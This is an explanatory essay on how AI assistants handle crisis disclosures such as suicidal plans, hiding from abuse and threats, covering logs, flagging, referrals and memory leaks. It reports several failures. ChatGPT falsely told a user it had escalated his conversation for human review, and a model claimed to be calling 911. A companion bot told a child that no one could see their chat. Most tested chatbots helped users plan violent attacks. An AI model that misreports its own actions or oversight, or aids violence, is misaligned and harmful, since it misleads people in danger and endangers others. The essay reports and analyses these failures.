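# How AI assistants should handle personal details disclosed in a crisis

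## What people disclose in a crisis and where the words go

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for homework, code and recipes, and some also turn to them when frightened, suicidal or furious with someone. Messages written in that state often include personal details, such as where the user is, what they have taken or whom they mean to hurt. A crisis disclosure is a personal detail that a user volunteers while apparently in danger, in distress or about to harm someone. The company behind the assistant has to decide how the assistant should respond to the disclosure, how long to keep it, who may read it, and whether to tell a relative, a helpline or the police.

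### Who confides, and how many

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes general-purpose chatbots as the de facto therapists of many people in crisis, without the clinical validation or shared standards that role would need. A shortage of therapists only partly explains this. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support, and 71.3% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. The most common reason for using a chatbot was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), followed by fear of judgment or misunderstanding (53.0%). Only 30.7% said they could not afford professional help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of chatbot use in mental health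 crises, also includes respondents who had a regular therapist and still went to a chatbot in the worst moment.

People who confide in chatbots tend to disclose serious problems. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined conversations with AI companions, which are chatbots made for friendship or romance. Of the conversations it classed as high in self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use.

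Only the companies can count such conversations across a whole service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

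These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warned that because such events are rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably, and that its detection system has to allow some false positives (harmless conversations marked as dangerous) to catch a useful share of the real ones. The 0.15% also leaves out people who only hint. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. Applying 0.15% to that total gives 1.8 million people a week, but this estimate is unreliable because the percentage is more than a year old and both the model and its users have changed. Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing the percentage in November 2026. OpenAI's post gave no estimate of how many users threaten other people or how many are hiding from someone.

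### The kinds of detail, and whose they are

Four kinds of detail recur in these messages. The first is location, which an ambulance crew and a stalker both need to find someone. The second is identity, which covers names, employers, phone numbers and anything else that picks out one person. The third is health, including diagnoses, medication, pregnancy, injuries and suicidal thoughts. The fourth is threats, or statements of what someone intends to do. A threat is harder to handle than an address because the intention can fade within the hour.

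Three invented conversations will serve as examples throughout.

In Case A, a woman has left a violent partner and is hiding in a friend's flat. She asks the assistant how to reach the nearest women's refuge and types in the flat's address so it can work out a route.

In Case B, a man writes late at night that he has pills beside him and has not made up his mind. He gives his full name and his street. He does not say whether he wants anyone to come.

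In Case C, a user complains for several messages about a colleague, whom he names in full. He then writes that he has bought a gun but does not say what it is for.

The details in a conversation often concern people other than the user. In case A, the address is the friend's home as well as the woman's hiding place, and her account of the violence is also information about her partner. Almost everything in case B is about the man himself, so a company could in principle ask him what he wants done with it. In case C, the name belongs to a colleague who does not know that the conversation exists, so he cannot object to what the company does with his name or take precautions. The user's consent therefore resolves very little in case C, though it might resolve a good deal in case B.

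### The path of a message

A message can pass through seven steps, from the assistant's reply to a courtroom, though not always in order. The company may store and scan a message while the assistant is still composing its answer. An ordinary message goes no further than storage.

The user's words first go to a model on the company's servers, which uses them to write a reply. At this point they serve the user's own purpose, which is to find a route to the refuge in case A and some kind of company in case B. The model may also refer the user to other support. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says it trains the model to respond to suicidal thoughts with compassion and to point people towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. All of this can happen before another person reads the conversation.

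Memory lets an assistant bring information from past conversations into later ones. The user's words stay with the same company, but they now serve a new purpose, which is to shape future conversations. Weeks after case A, a request for a nearby restaurant could lead the assistant to mention the address of the flat, where anyone with the account password could see it. Forgetting can also harm users. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues complained that ChatGPT often forgets what it has been told, which made the participant feel worse.

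The log is the company's stored copy of the conversation. It exists even if the assistant can't recall anything, and the company can delete it on a different schedule. The company can use the log for its own purposes, which include running the service, investigating abuse and anything else its privacy policy allows. A court can also order the company to produce the log, so a detail can reach the police even if no system ever flagged it.

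Next, an automated system may flag the conversation as risky. The software now processes the user's words to detect danger, which is not why the user wrote them. Claude.ai uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide. A hit brings up a banner with crisis services for the user's region, according to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm. A flag can lead to nothing more than this banner. The man in case B would see the same phone number as a novelist working on a chapter about suicide.

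When a conversation is flagged for human review, a staff member the user never meant to address reads it to decide what to do, and learns his name. In case C, the reviewer has to judge whether the user's mentions of the colleague and the gun are connected. The reviewer may have only the text to go on, since someone reading a log cannot see the user's face or call the colleague to ask how things are at work.

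After review, the company may share what the user disclosed with people outside it. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) distinguish alerts from proactive referrals. An alert goes to a parent, a contact the user chose or a crisis service. OpenAI, for example, can notify parents about possible self-harm by a teenager, and in July 2026 it extended these notices to cases where it has closed a linked teen account over violent threats. For adults, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a trusted contact feature. A proactive referral is a report the company makes to police or another authority without being asked, and it may include account information along with the conversation. An alert mainly results in care, while a referral can make the conversation an investigative lead.

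Neither the company nor the user then controls the words, and police, prosecutors and courts may use them to punish the user. In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Cheon and colleagues recount that automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, the company notified law enforcement, and she was arrested on a charge of making written threats. They argue that even when preventing harm justifies a referral, using the same conversation in a prosecution needs its own justification.

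### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004 and developed it in a 2010 book. According to the theory, people always share information within some setting, each setting has norms about where the information may go, and sharing is proper when it follows those norms. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's heart but not tell the patient's employer, although neither disclosure makes the information public. Whether sharing follows these norms is a better question to ask at each step than whether the information is still private, because a user who types a message into a company's service has already shared it with the company.

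Cheon and colleagues describe each movement of information by the theory's five elements. In case A they come out as follows:

- The sender is the woman.
- The recipient is the assistant, and through it the company that runs it.
- The information subject, the person whom the information is about, is again the woman, though the friend who owns the flat is a subject too.
- The information type is a location.
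- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves. Here it is that the address serves to plan a route to the refuge.

If any one element changes, the flow of information is different, and someone has to judge again whether it is acceptable. Suppose the assistant repeats the address next month to another person who has opened the woman's account. Only the recipient and the occasion have changed, and the company has published nothing, but this may be the worst thing that could happen to her. Suppose instead that she agrees to have the address passed to the refuge so that a driver can collect her. The recipient has changed again, but the new transmission principle is her consent, and few people would object. Sending a police patrol to the flat without her knowledge is harder to judge, because she might be grateful, or she might have good reasons for not having called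 the police herself.

The theory is good at showing where a new justification is needed, but it cannot supply the norms, and few have settled for conversations with AI. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge this. Under their baseline, a company may use a conversation only to provide responses and must justify any other use. They call this a normative choice rather than a custom they observed among users. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to disclose. A critic who thinks first of the colleague in case C could reasonably prefer a different baseline.

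### Why the same detail can help or harm

The central difficulty is that the same detail can often help or harm. The address in case A guides a driver from the refuge, but it would also guide the partner. The street in case B could bring paramedics in time, or it could bring armed officers to the door of a man who only wanted to talk. The colleague's name in case C makes a warning possible, but if the gun is for hunting, it also makes the user a suspect.

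The case for passing details on is strongest where nobody else knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew about her sleeplessness and anxiety, and later heard the word depression. Any of these people would have learned of the suicidal thoughts from an alert, though nobody can say whether it would have saved her. When a user threatens others, silence can also put strangers at risk. In Tumbler Ridge, Canada, a user killed eight people after OpenAI had suspended their account without telling the police.

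But intervention can harm the person it is meant to help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that "active rescue", the sending of emergency services to someone in a suicidal crisis, is often fraught, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines altogether because a call might end in an involuntary psychiatric hold. Suicide is also hard to predict. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Sending help to everyone in such a group would mostly reach people who would have lived anyway, and some of them would be hospitalised when they did not want to be or lose their jobs as a result.

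People in crisis know that telling a professional can have consequences, and this affects whom they tell. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, if admitted to hospital, would have had nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's. These people turn to an assistant partly because they believe that telling it won't lead to any action.

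The same researchers asked participants to rank six possible replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, and scored how far each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation. On a scale from −3 to +3, the score averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. So the people most likely to need outside help had the weakest preference for it, though a score near zero means that on average they were indifferent rather than opposed. The ranking concerned a hypothetical message, and people's preferences don't show what would keep them safe. But those preferences are relevant to what people will type. If users in the position of the man in case B come to expect that someone will be sent to their home, some will leave out the street and others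 will not write at all.

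## What the assistant should say, ask and promise

A person in crisis sees the assistant's reply first, and often sees nothing else of how their disclosure is handled. The model writes the reply in seconds, from little more than the user's words, and has to choose what to ask, which services to name, and what to tell a user who asks who else will read the conversation.

### Asking where someone is

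An assistant needs to know the user's country, and sometimes the region, to name a crisis line the user can reach, and it needs a rough starting point if the user wants directions. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that ChatGPT offers localised crisis resources. A street name doesn't help it choose them. Asking "Which country are you in?" therefore fits data minimisation better than asking "What's your address?" Data minimisation is the principle that a company should collect, store and share no more personal data than the purpose requires.

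Asking for an exact address can also mislead. The man in case B has already typed his street. If the assistant asks for the house number, he may reasonably conclude that an ambulance is coming, so he may not call one. An assistant that can't send anybody should tell him to give the address to the emergency operator, who can send help.

An assistant should generally not repeat a user's address, because anyone who picks up the phone will see the newest message first. Emergency operators read an address back because one wrong digit sends the crew to the wrong door, but an assistant rarely has that reason. If the user wants a route, the assistant can start it from a nearby station or junction.

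### Asking about plan, means, timing and target

Crisis lines ask about suicide directly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), which members of the public can also learn. It uses plain questions such as "are you thinking of hurting yourself?" and "do you have a plan?" Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no significant rise in suicidal thoughts among participants asked about suicide, so fear of planting the idea is a poor reason to avoid the question. The primer points out that people can also move towards a crisis and back within one conversation, so a reassuring answer at the start may not stay true.

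In case B the assistant should first ask whether the man has taken any of the pills. If he has, this is a medical emergency, and the assistant should give him the emergency number before anything else. If he hasn't, the assistant can ask whether he is thinking of killing himself tonight, and whether he could put the pills somewhere harder to reach or give them to a neighbour. It has no reason to discuss how many would be fatal.

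Case C is harder because the answers could be used against the person who gives them. OpenAI notifies police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing. If an assistant asks for those three things, the user's answers could provide whatever details the referral lacked. The user would think he was talking to someone who wanted to calm him down, while his answers went into a log that company staff and police might later read.

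A workable rule is for the assistant to ask only questions whose answers would change its next reply. It can ask "What were you thinking of doing with the gun?" because the answer helps it tell whether the user is a hunter or a man who needs talking down. It shouldn't ask "What time does he finish work?", since the answer would help only an attacker or an investigator. One more detail might save the colleague's life, but a user who feels interrogated can end the conversation, and then the assistant has lost its chance to calm him. This is a judgement about how angry people behave, and evidence could show it is wrong.

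Many chatbots have failed at the more basic task of refusing to help users plan violence. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in late 2025 by posing as users interested in committing violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, about 75% of replies gave actionable help and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Character.AI gave out the address of a political party's headquarters and asked whether the user was "planning a little raid". Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that Claude's refusals often included crisis-line resources. Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models, so these rates describe older systems.

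The assistant should avoid feeding the user's anger as well as refuse to give instructions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded what assistants wrote in real conversations, and counted an assistant as facilitating violence even where the user had shown no clear plan or wish to hurt anyone. One example in its coding guide is an assistant writing "You should want blood." In case C, the assistant can accept that the user feels humiliated without agreeing that the colleague deserves what is coming to him.

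### Naming a crisis line and staying in the conversation

The assistant should give the emergency number first when harm may be minutes away, for example if the user has swallowed something, is holding a weapon or can hear someone at the door. If the danger is less immediate, it should instead suggest contacting a crisis line or a trusted person. OpenAI says ChatGPT similarly encourages people to contact professionals or loved ones, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases.

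The two best-known published documents on model behaviour broadly agree with this. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should respond supportively, point to help, and not presume immediate physical danger unless the context suggests it. It also must not give out private information about people, even if it is somewhere online, which matters if the user in case C asks where the colleague lives. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should direct users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, even in products where a business has restricted its topics. A user may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only while nothing indicates risk.

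After naming a service, the assistant should keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis, which may itself be harmful. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the people with the most markers of risk had no preference on average between crisis resources and continued conversation. That is a reason to offer both. For example, the assistant can give the number, offer to help work out what to say on the call, and keep talking if the user doesn't want to ring yet. After an overdose, conversation is a poor substitute for an ambulance, so every further reply should return to the need to call one.

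Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a way to build such behaviour around an existing model. A small classifier reads each new message with all the earlier ones and sorts it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A second model, the pass-gate, reasons about anything marked as risky and filters out exaggeration, metaphor and accounts of past events with no sign of current danger. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the model that writes the reply a protocol. The protocol draws on clinical guidelines, suicide-risk screening questions and safety planning, in which a person lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

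The researchers built 200 patient profiles from real mental health narratives and had a language model play the patients. When the system first confirmed a risk, they continued the conversation in two versions, one with the protocol and one without. Licensed psychologists who didn't know about the two versions then rated the replies. To count as "proper escalation", a reply had to be clear and proportionate, with questions that brought out the risk, suitable crisis resources, the right urgency and some follow-up. Other categories covered replies that did too little, did too much or ignored the risk.

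| Model writing the reply | Proper escalation without the protocol | Proper escalation with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |

These probabilities are estimates, and some are imprecise. The range for GPT-5-chat without the protocol is 27.9% to 85.9%. The psychologists agreed only moderately about which replies were appropriate, the patients were simulated, and most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company. Still, the protocol clearly improved both models' replies without any retraining.

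The system was often late to detect danger. In 14.0% of the risky conversations it was one turn behind the psychologists, and in another 20.8% it was two or more turns behind. With a two-turn delay, the man in case B could get two ordinary replies while the pills are beside him. Many safety tests would miss this because they score the content of an answer but not its timing. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists the categories that such tests use. MinorBench, a set of tests for children's use of chatbots, defines its self-harm category as content that encourages, promotes or instructs on self-harm, so a cheerful answer to a frightened child could pass.

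### What the assistant must not claim

An assistant must not claim that the conversation is confidential, that nobody will read it, or that help is coming when it has contacted no one. The first two claims are false on most services. OpenAI, for example, says that trained staff review the conversations its systems flag. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* recounts how a researcher pretended to be 12 and a Character.AI persona gave the assurance that "no one can see us". The remark now appears in a public bankruptcy filing.

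Assistants have also invented safety procedures. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks in the delusion that the world's fate lay in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of their conversation. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". Hours later it said the conversation had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. Both claims were false. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor see whether an automatic flag existed. Another user, who later provoked police into killing him, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

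The same kind of invention is more dangerous when someone needs rescue. The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run news site, put three emergencies to 23 models, three times each, for *The Emergency Protocol* (2026). When told that someone was at the door, one model said it was calling 911, which it could not do. The site is a weak source for how common such replies are, but even one could persuade a person to hide and wait for police nobody has called.

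Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of what the product can do, and regularly testing whether it describes itself honestly. Anthropic's constitution already sets the general rule that Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". But a model can't honestly describe a process that its maker hasn't described. Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno address this problem in *AI Accomplices?*, a paper on violent content that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published on 23 November 2026. They compared three developers, Anthropic, Baidu and Meta, starting with what each says on its own website. An earlier paper of theirs, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, compared four developers' statements with their chatbots' answers. It says that a patchwork of trade agreements, national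 rules, voluntary principles and terms of use governs the relationship between developers and users.

Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, discusses the November paper alongside two conversations that Anthropic reported to police. He finds that the company's policies set out what it may do about a threat, but not who decides, how fast or at what threshold, and that Claude doesn't have this information either. In one case, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive on a Friday and the company notified the police the following Tuesday. An assistant that hints that staff are watching over the conversation would therefore be wrong about the timing, even where the company does eventually act.

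A truthful answer to "will you tell anyone?" can be short: "I can't contact anyone myself. The company keeps this conversation, and staff may read it if software flags it. In serious cases they might contact the police. I don't know whether that will happen here." Each company would have to check this wording against its own practice, and an assistant that can make calls would need a different first sentence.

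It is less clear whether the assistant should offer this before anyone asks. A warning at the first sign of distress would be most candid and would let people decide what to reveal. But it would also sound like a police caution, and some users would stop typing just when they had begun to ask for help. It is better to give a general notice before a crisis, when someone opens an account. During a crisis, the assistant can leave the subject alone until the user asks or shows that they are relying on secrecy. If someone writes "I'm only telling you because nobody will ever see this", the assistant has to correct them, because carrying on would imply that they were right.

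### Whether the assistant should contact help itself

Some assistants can send email or place calls, so they could truthfully say "I'm calling someone." This could greatly help a person who is hiding or too unwell to speak. If the user asks for the call, it is an ordinary task with high stakes. The assistant should confirm whom to contact and what to pass on, then report exactly what happened, including whether anyone answered.

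Contact without the user's agreement is much harder to justify. One argument for it is that people may tell a chatbot what they hide from their therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did with her suicidal thoughts. Another is that company staff may take days to act on a conversation, and an overdose can kill sooner. And if a friend who read the same messages would call an ambulance, it seems odd not to expect the same of a system that can make the call.

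The friend, however, knows one person, while the assistant applies its judgement to hundreds of millions. On single messages written by people, the detector that Areias and colleagues built caught 88% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI reports that about 150 in every 100,000 users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. If that many are in danger and every user sends one message, the detector would flag 132 of them and about 2,000 other people. About fifteen of every sixteen automatic calls would then be about someone who wasn't in danger. Real users send many messages, which would make this proportion worse, and further checks would improve it, but with so many false alarms, a good detector isn't enough to justify automatic calls.

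Some of those calls would do harm, because an unexpected police visit is dangerous for some people. Malicious users could also type a fake confession with somebody else's address to send armed officers there. An assistant can't see the person or hear slurred speech, and it may be unable to answer an emergency operator's questions. Emergency calls usually go to a local centre, so a call placed from a server may reach the wrong one.

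OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that discourage their models from acting alone. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec bars its models from acting as an "enforcer of laws or morality". Anthropic's constitution has Claude rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for such reports. Both rules concern wrongdoing, so they fit case C better than case B, where the man has done nothing wrong, but the reasons about judgement and mistakes still apply to him.

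*Between 998 and 911*, from NYU's Center on Tech Policy, proposes that a person review any referral to the authorities, and that referrals be limited to credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. It treats the US crisis line, 988, as a possible route to support. The best rule at present is for the model itself to contact help only if the user asks or has agreed in advance, and otherwise to urge the user to call. This rule is hardest to defend when someone writes that they have taken an overdose, gives an address and stops replying, because few of the worries about misreading apply and the person may no longer be able to call. A company that wants its assistant to act in that situation should first arrange with emergency services how to route the call to the right operator, and tell users about the arrangement before they need it.

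### Working through case A

In case A, the violent partner may know the woman's passcode, or the two may share an account that displays her conversations on a tablet he still has. The assistant can't tell whether either is true, and he may read anything it writes.

The first question should therefore be "Are you safe right now, and could anyone else see this phone or account?" If she is in immediate danger, the assistant should give the emergency number before asking this. If someone might be reading, it should suggest that she continue on her friend's phone, signed out of her own accounts, or call from that phone. It should keep that reply short and not mention the flat, the refuge or her plans, because her partner could read anything it adds.

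She may not need directions, because many refuges keep their addresses secret and admit people through a helpline. A route to a building she found online could take her to a closed office. The assistant should give her a domestic abuse helpline for her country and explain that the staff can find her a place and arrange how she gets there. If they give her a meeting point, she can plan the journey from a station near the flat. The assistant never needs to repeat the friend's address, and it shouldn't ask for the partner's name, which wouldn't help with the helpline or the journey.

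She may ask whether to delete the conversation. Deleting it removes the address from the visible history, along with any automatic title, such as "Route to women's refuge", that could give her away. But her partner may notice a gap, and she may later want the messages as evidence. A helpline adviser can help her weigh this better than the assistant can. The assistant can explain that deleting a conversation from her screen may not immediately remove the company's copy, and that signing out on one device may leave the account open on another. It shouldn't assure her that her partner can't see the conversation, because it has no way of knowing.

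## What the assistant should remember afterwards

The man in case B may return to the assistant the next evening and ask for help with a cover letter. Whether it still has a record of the pills depends mostly on how the company built its memory feature, and usually very little on him. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had entries containing health information.

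### From a message to a later prompt

A language model doesn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next by itself. The service around it supplies the memory. The service has a model read the conversation and write down whatever looks useful, such as "The user lives on Mill Street," then stores that sentence with the user's account. When a new conversation begins, the service retrieves some or all of the stored sentences and adds them to the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it replies.

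*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest memory design as p = [M ‖ q], where the prompt p joins everything in the memory store, M, with the user's new message, q. Many deployed assistants work this way, so a question about soup can follow a stored sentence about suicidal thoughts, which the model has to identify as irrelevant. Other systems compare the meaning of each stored sentence with the new message and pass only the close matches to the model.

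An assistant can save details from a chat, or it can search old chats and pull out passages. Claude saves topics as the user chats and, on paid plans, can also search old conversations, showing the user each search. ChatGPT has separate settings for saved memories and chat history, though its newest version draws on past chats to keep a broader summary up to date. A saved sentence can remain after its chat is gone, and it loses the words around it. For example, the service may keep "has pills at home" but not "I've put them in the bin". A search can recover the missing words, but it may also bring back the name of the man's street.

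### What the companies say about sensitive details

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. But it also warns on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. Research findings are closer to the warning. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five assistants details about two invented people in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. In June and July 2026, free ChatGPT accounts kept 91% of the health details.

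Claude has the stricter default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it stores topics such as health, religion or gender identity only if the user turns on a setting for them. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. But Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, so the default could exclude the suicidal thoughts in case B and still save the street.

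Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that when Memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise replies. Google blurs a device's location to an area of more than three square kilometres, with at least 1,000 users, before storing it with the user's activity. It doesn't blur an address that the user types, because the address is part of the chat. Meta AI had long-term memory in early 2026, but Jarin and colleagues had to leave the assistant out of their tests because it lost the feature during the study.

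The other three services all offer a temporary mode. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describe two of these modes in detail. The main controls compare as follows.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | Can leave behind a saved memory made from it | Leaves behind memory entries made from it | Stops Gemini using that chat to personalise replies |
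| Temporary chat | Creates no memories, but can read old ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" | Creates no memories | Creates no memories |
| How long the company keeps a temporary chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | 72 hours |

A ChatGPT user who wants it to forget a fact has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact came up, and any file or connected app that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. Temporary chats avoid much of this work, but the user has to choose one before typing anything, and someone who is frightened or has pills beside them is unlikely to think of it.

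### How memory goes wrong

The most obvious failure is that a past crisis turns up in an unrelated task. Suppose the man in case B asks the assistant to write to his landlord about late rent, and the draft says that he has recently been suicidal. If he sends it without reading closely, his landlord will find out. Something similar can happen when an assistant sends the message itself. When Jarin and colleagues prompted Gemini to send emails, 31.9% of their attempts disclosed a stored detail that was not in the current conversation. The leaked details included emergency surgery after a miscarriage and drinking to the point of blackouts. The researchers were trying to provoke leaks, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary emails contain them.

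Facts also go out of date. If the woman in case A moves from her friend's flat to a refuge in another town, the assistant's memory may still list the flat as her address, with no date attached. ChatGPT can use a remembered location to refine a web search, so if she asks for a late-night pharmacy, it could send her back to the area where her partner is looking for her. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for assistants' memory, includes the test memory "I am currently experiencing domestic violence." Unless that memory is updated, it will still include the word "currently" years later. A service should store the date with each fact, and the assistant should ask which town she is in now before relying on the stored address.

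If a woman shares an account with her partner, he could ask what the assistant remembers about him, and it would answer as if she had asked. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, general questions like this got ChatGPT to disclose 31% of the invented details. Asking about each detail by name got about 71%, while the memory page in the settings displayed only 40%. So even if she finds no address on that page, her partner might still get it by asking.

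Deletion is also less reliable than it looks. Anthropic's previous memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary of the user, but the current one keeps the entries, so users who rely on the old rule would be mistaken. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the stored memories, then waited 48 hours before asking again. Averaged over their tests, ChatGPT still disclosed the right detail in 17.8% of replies, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The details Replika disclosed included suicidal thoughts. Some correct replies may have been guesses, although the researchers chose unusual details to make this less likely. They tested only two invented people, on free accounts, so the ranking of the companies is less certain than the finding that information often remained after deletion.

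### The case for remembering

If a company avoided all of this by remembering nothing about a crisis, it would miss some dangers. In April 2026 OpenAI said that some risks become clear only over time, because a message that looks harmless can belong to a worrying pattern across several conversations. In case C, the user might ask on Monday when his colleague's shift ends and on Thursday how to buy ammunition. An assistant that doesn't remember the first question may assume the second comes from a hunter. In case B, a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is more worrying the night after the man wrote about his pills.

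OpenAI has some evidence that carrying this context forward helps. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. In internal tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If only 20% of replies were safe before, a 39% relative improvement would bring that to about 28%, which would still be poor. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so we can infer little from them about typical conversations.

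Remembering can also help with practical requests. In *Keep It InMind*, an assistant that knows a user has disclosed domestic violence should respond to a later request for temporary accommodation by mentioning shelters and safety resources, where an ordinary assistant might list cheap hotels. Repeating painful facts is also tiring, and the 12 disabled Americans whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed were relieved that, with memory, they no longer had to explain their disability each time. But the same feature also brought their disability into conversations where it didn't belong.

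### Do models keep remembered facts in their place?

Researchers began testing models against contextual integrity before memory became a standard feature. ConfAIde, a 2024 benchmark, gave models secrets along with tasks such as summarising a meeting, and GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens, from the same year, tested simulated agents that use tools, where a model might leak a secret while sending a message. Both typically involved only one or a few secrets, whereas an assistant's memory may hold hundreds of facts about a long-time user.

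*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test closer to that situation. The researchers generated ten fictional people with about 147 personal details each, and asked models to write messages for them, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. GPT-5 judged whether each detail was necessary or inappropriate for each task while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. To exclude borderline cases, the researchers scored only the details on which all three agreed. Each model wrote every message five times, and a detail counted as a violation if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. Completeness measured how many of the necessary details the model included.

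| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some of the leaks were absurd. One message told a university's financial aid office about a new dose of blood pressure medication, and another gave an employer's benefits office a divorce case number. Models often identified the relevant area of life but shared too much from it. Telling GPT-5 to be careful reduced the violations, but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed.

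These percentages are worst cases over many messages, which is the right measure because a single leak exposes a secret. If a model reveals a detail with probability p in each message, the chance of at least one leak in n independent messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% risk per message becomes about 40% after 50 messages. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each task.

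*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the benchmark's memories make sense only alongside others, and that the public release lacks labels for much of the data. All the models in the table are also old by now. Pulipaka and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones on 200 cases in which a stored fact had no bearing on the question. The median model failed in 53% of cases. GPT-5.2 failed in 4%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18% and Gemini 3 Pro in 59.5%. The researchers had searched for cases that models were likely to fail, and one bad answer out of three was enough to fail a case, so failure rates in everyday use should be lower. The wide spread between models suggests that developers can reduce the problem considerably.

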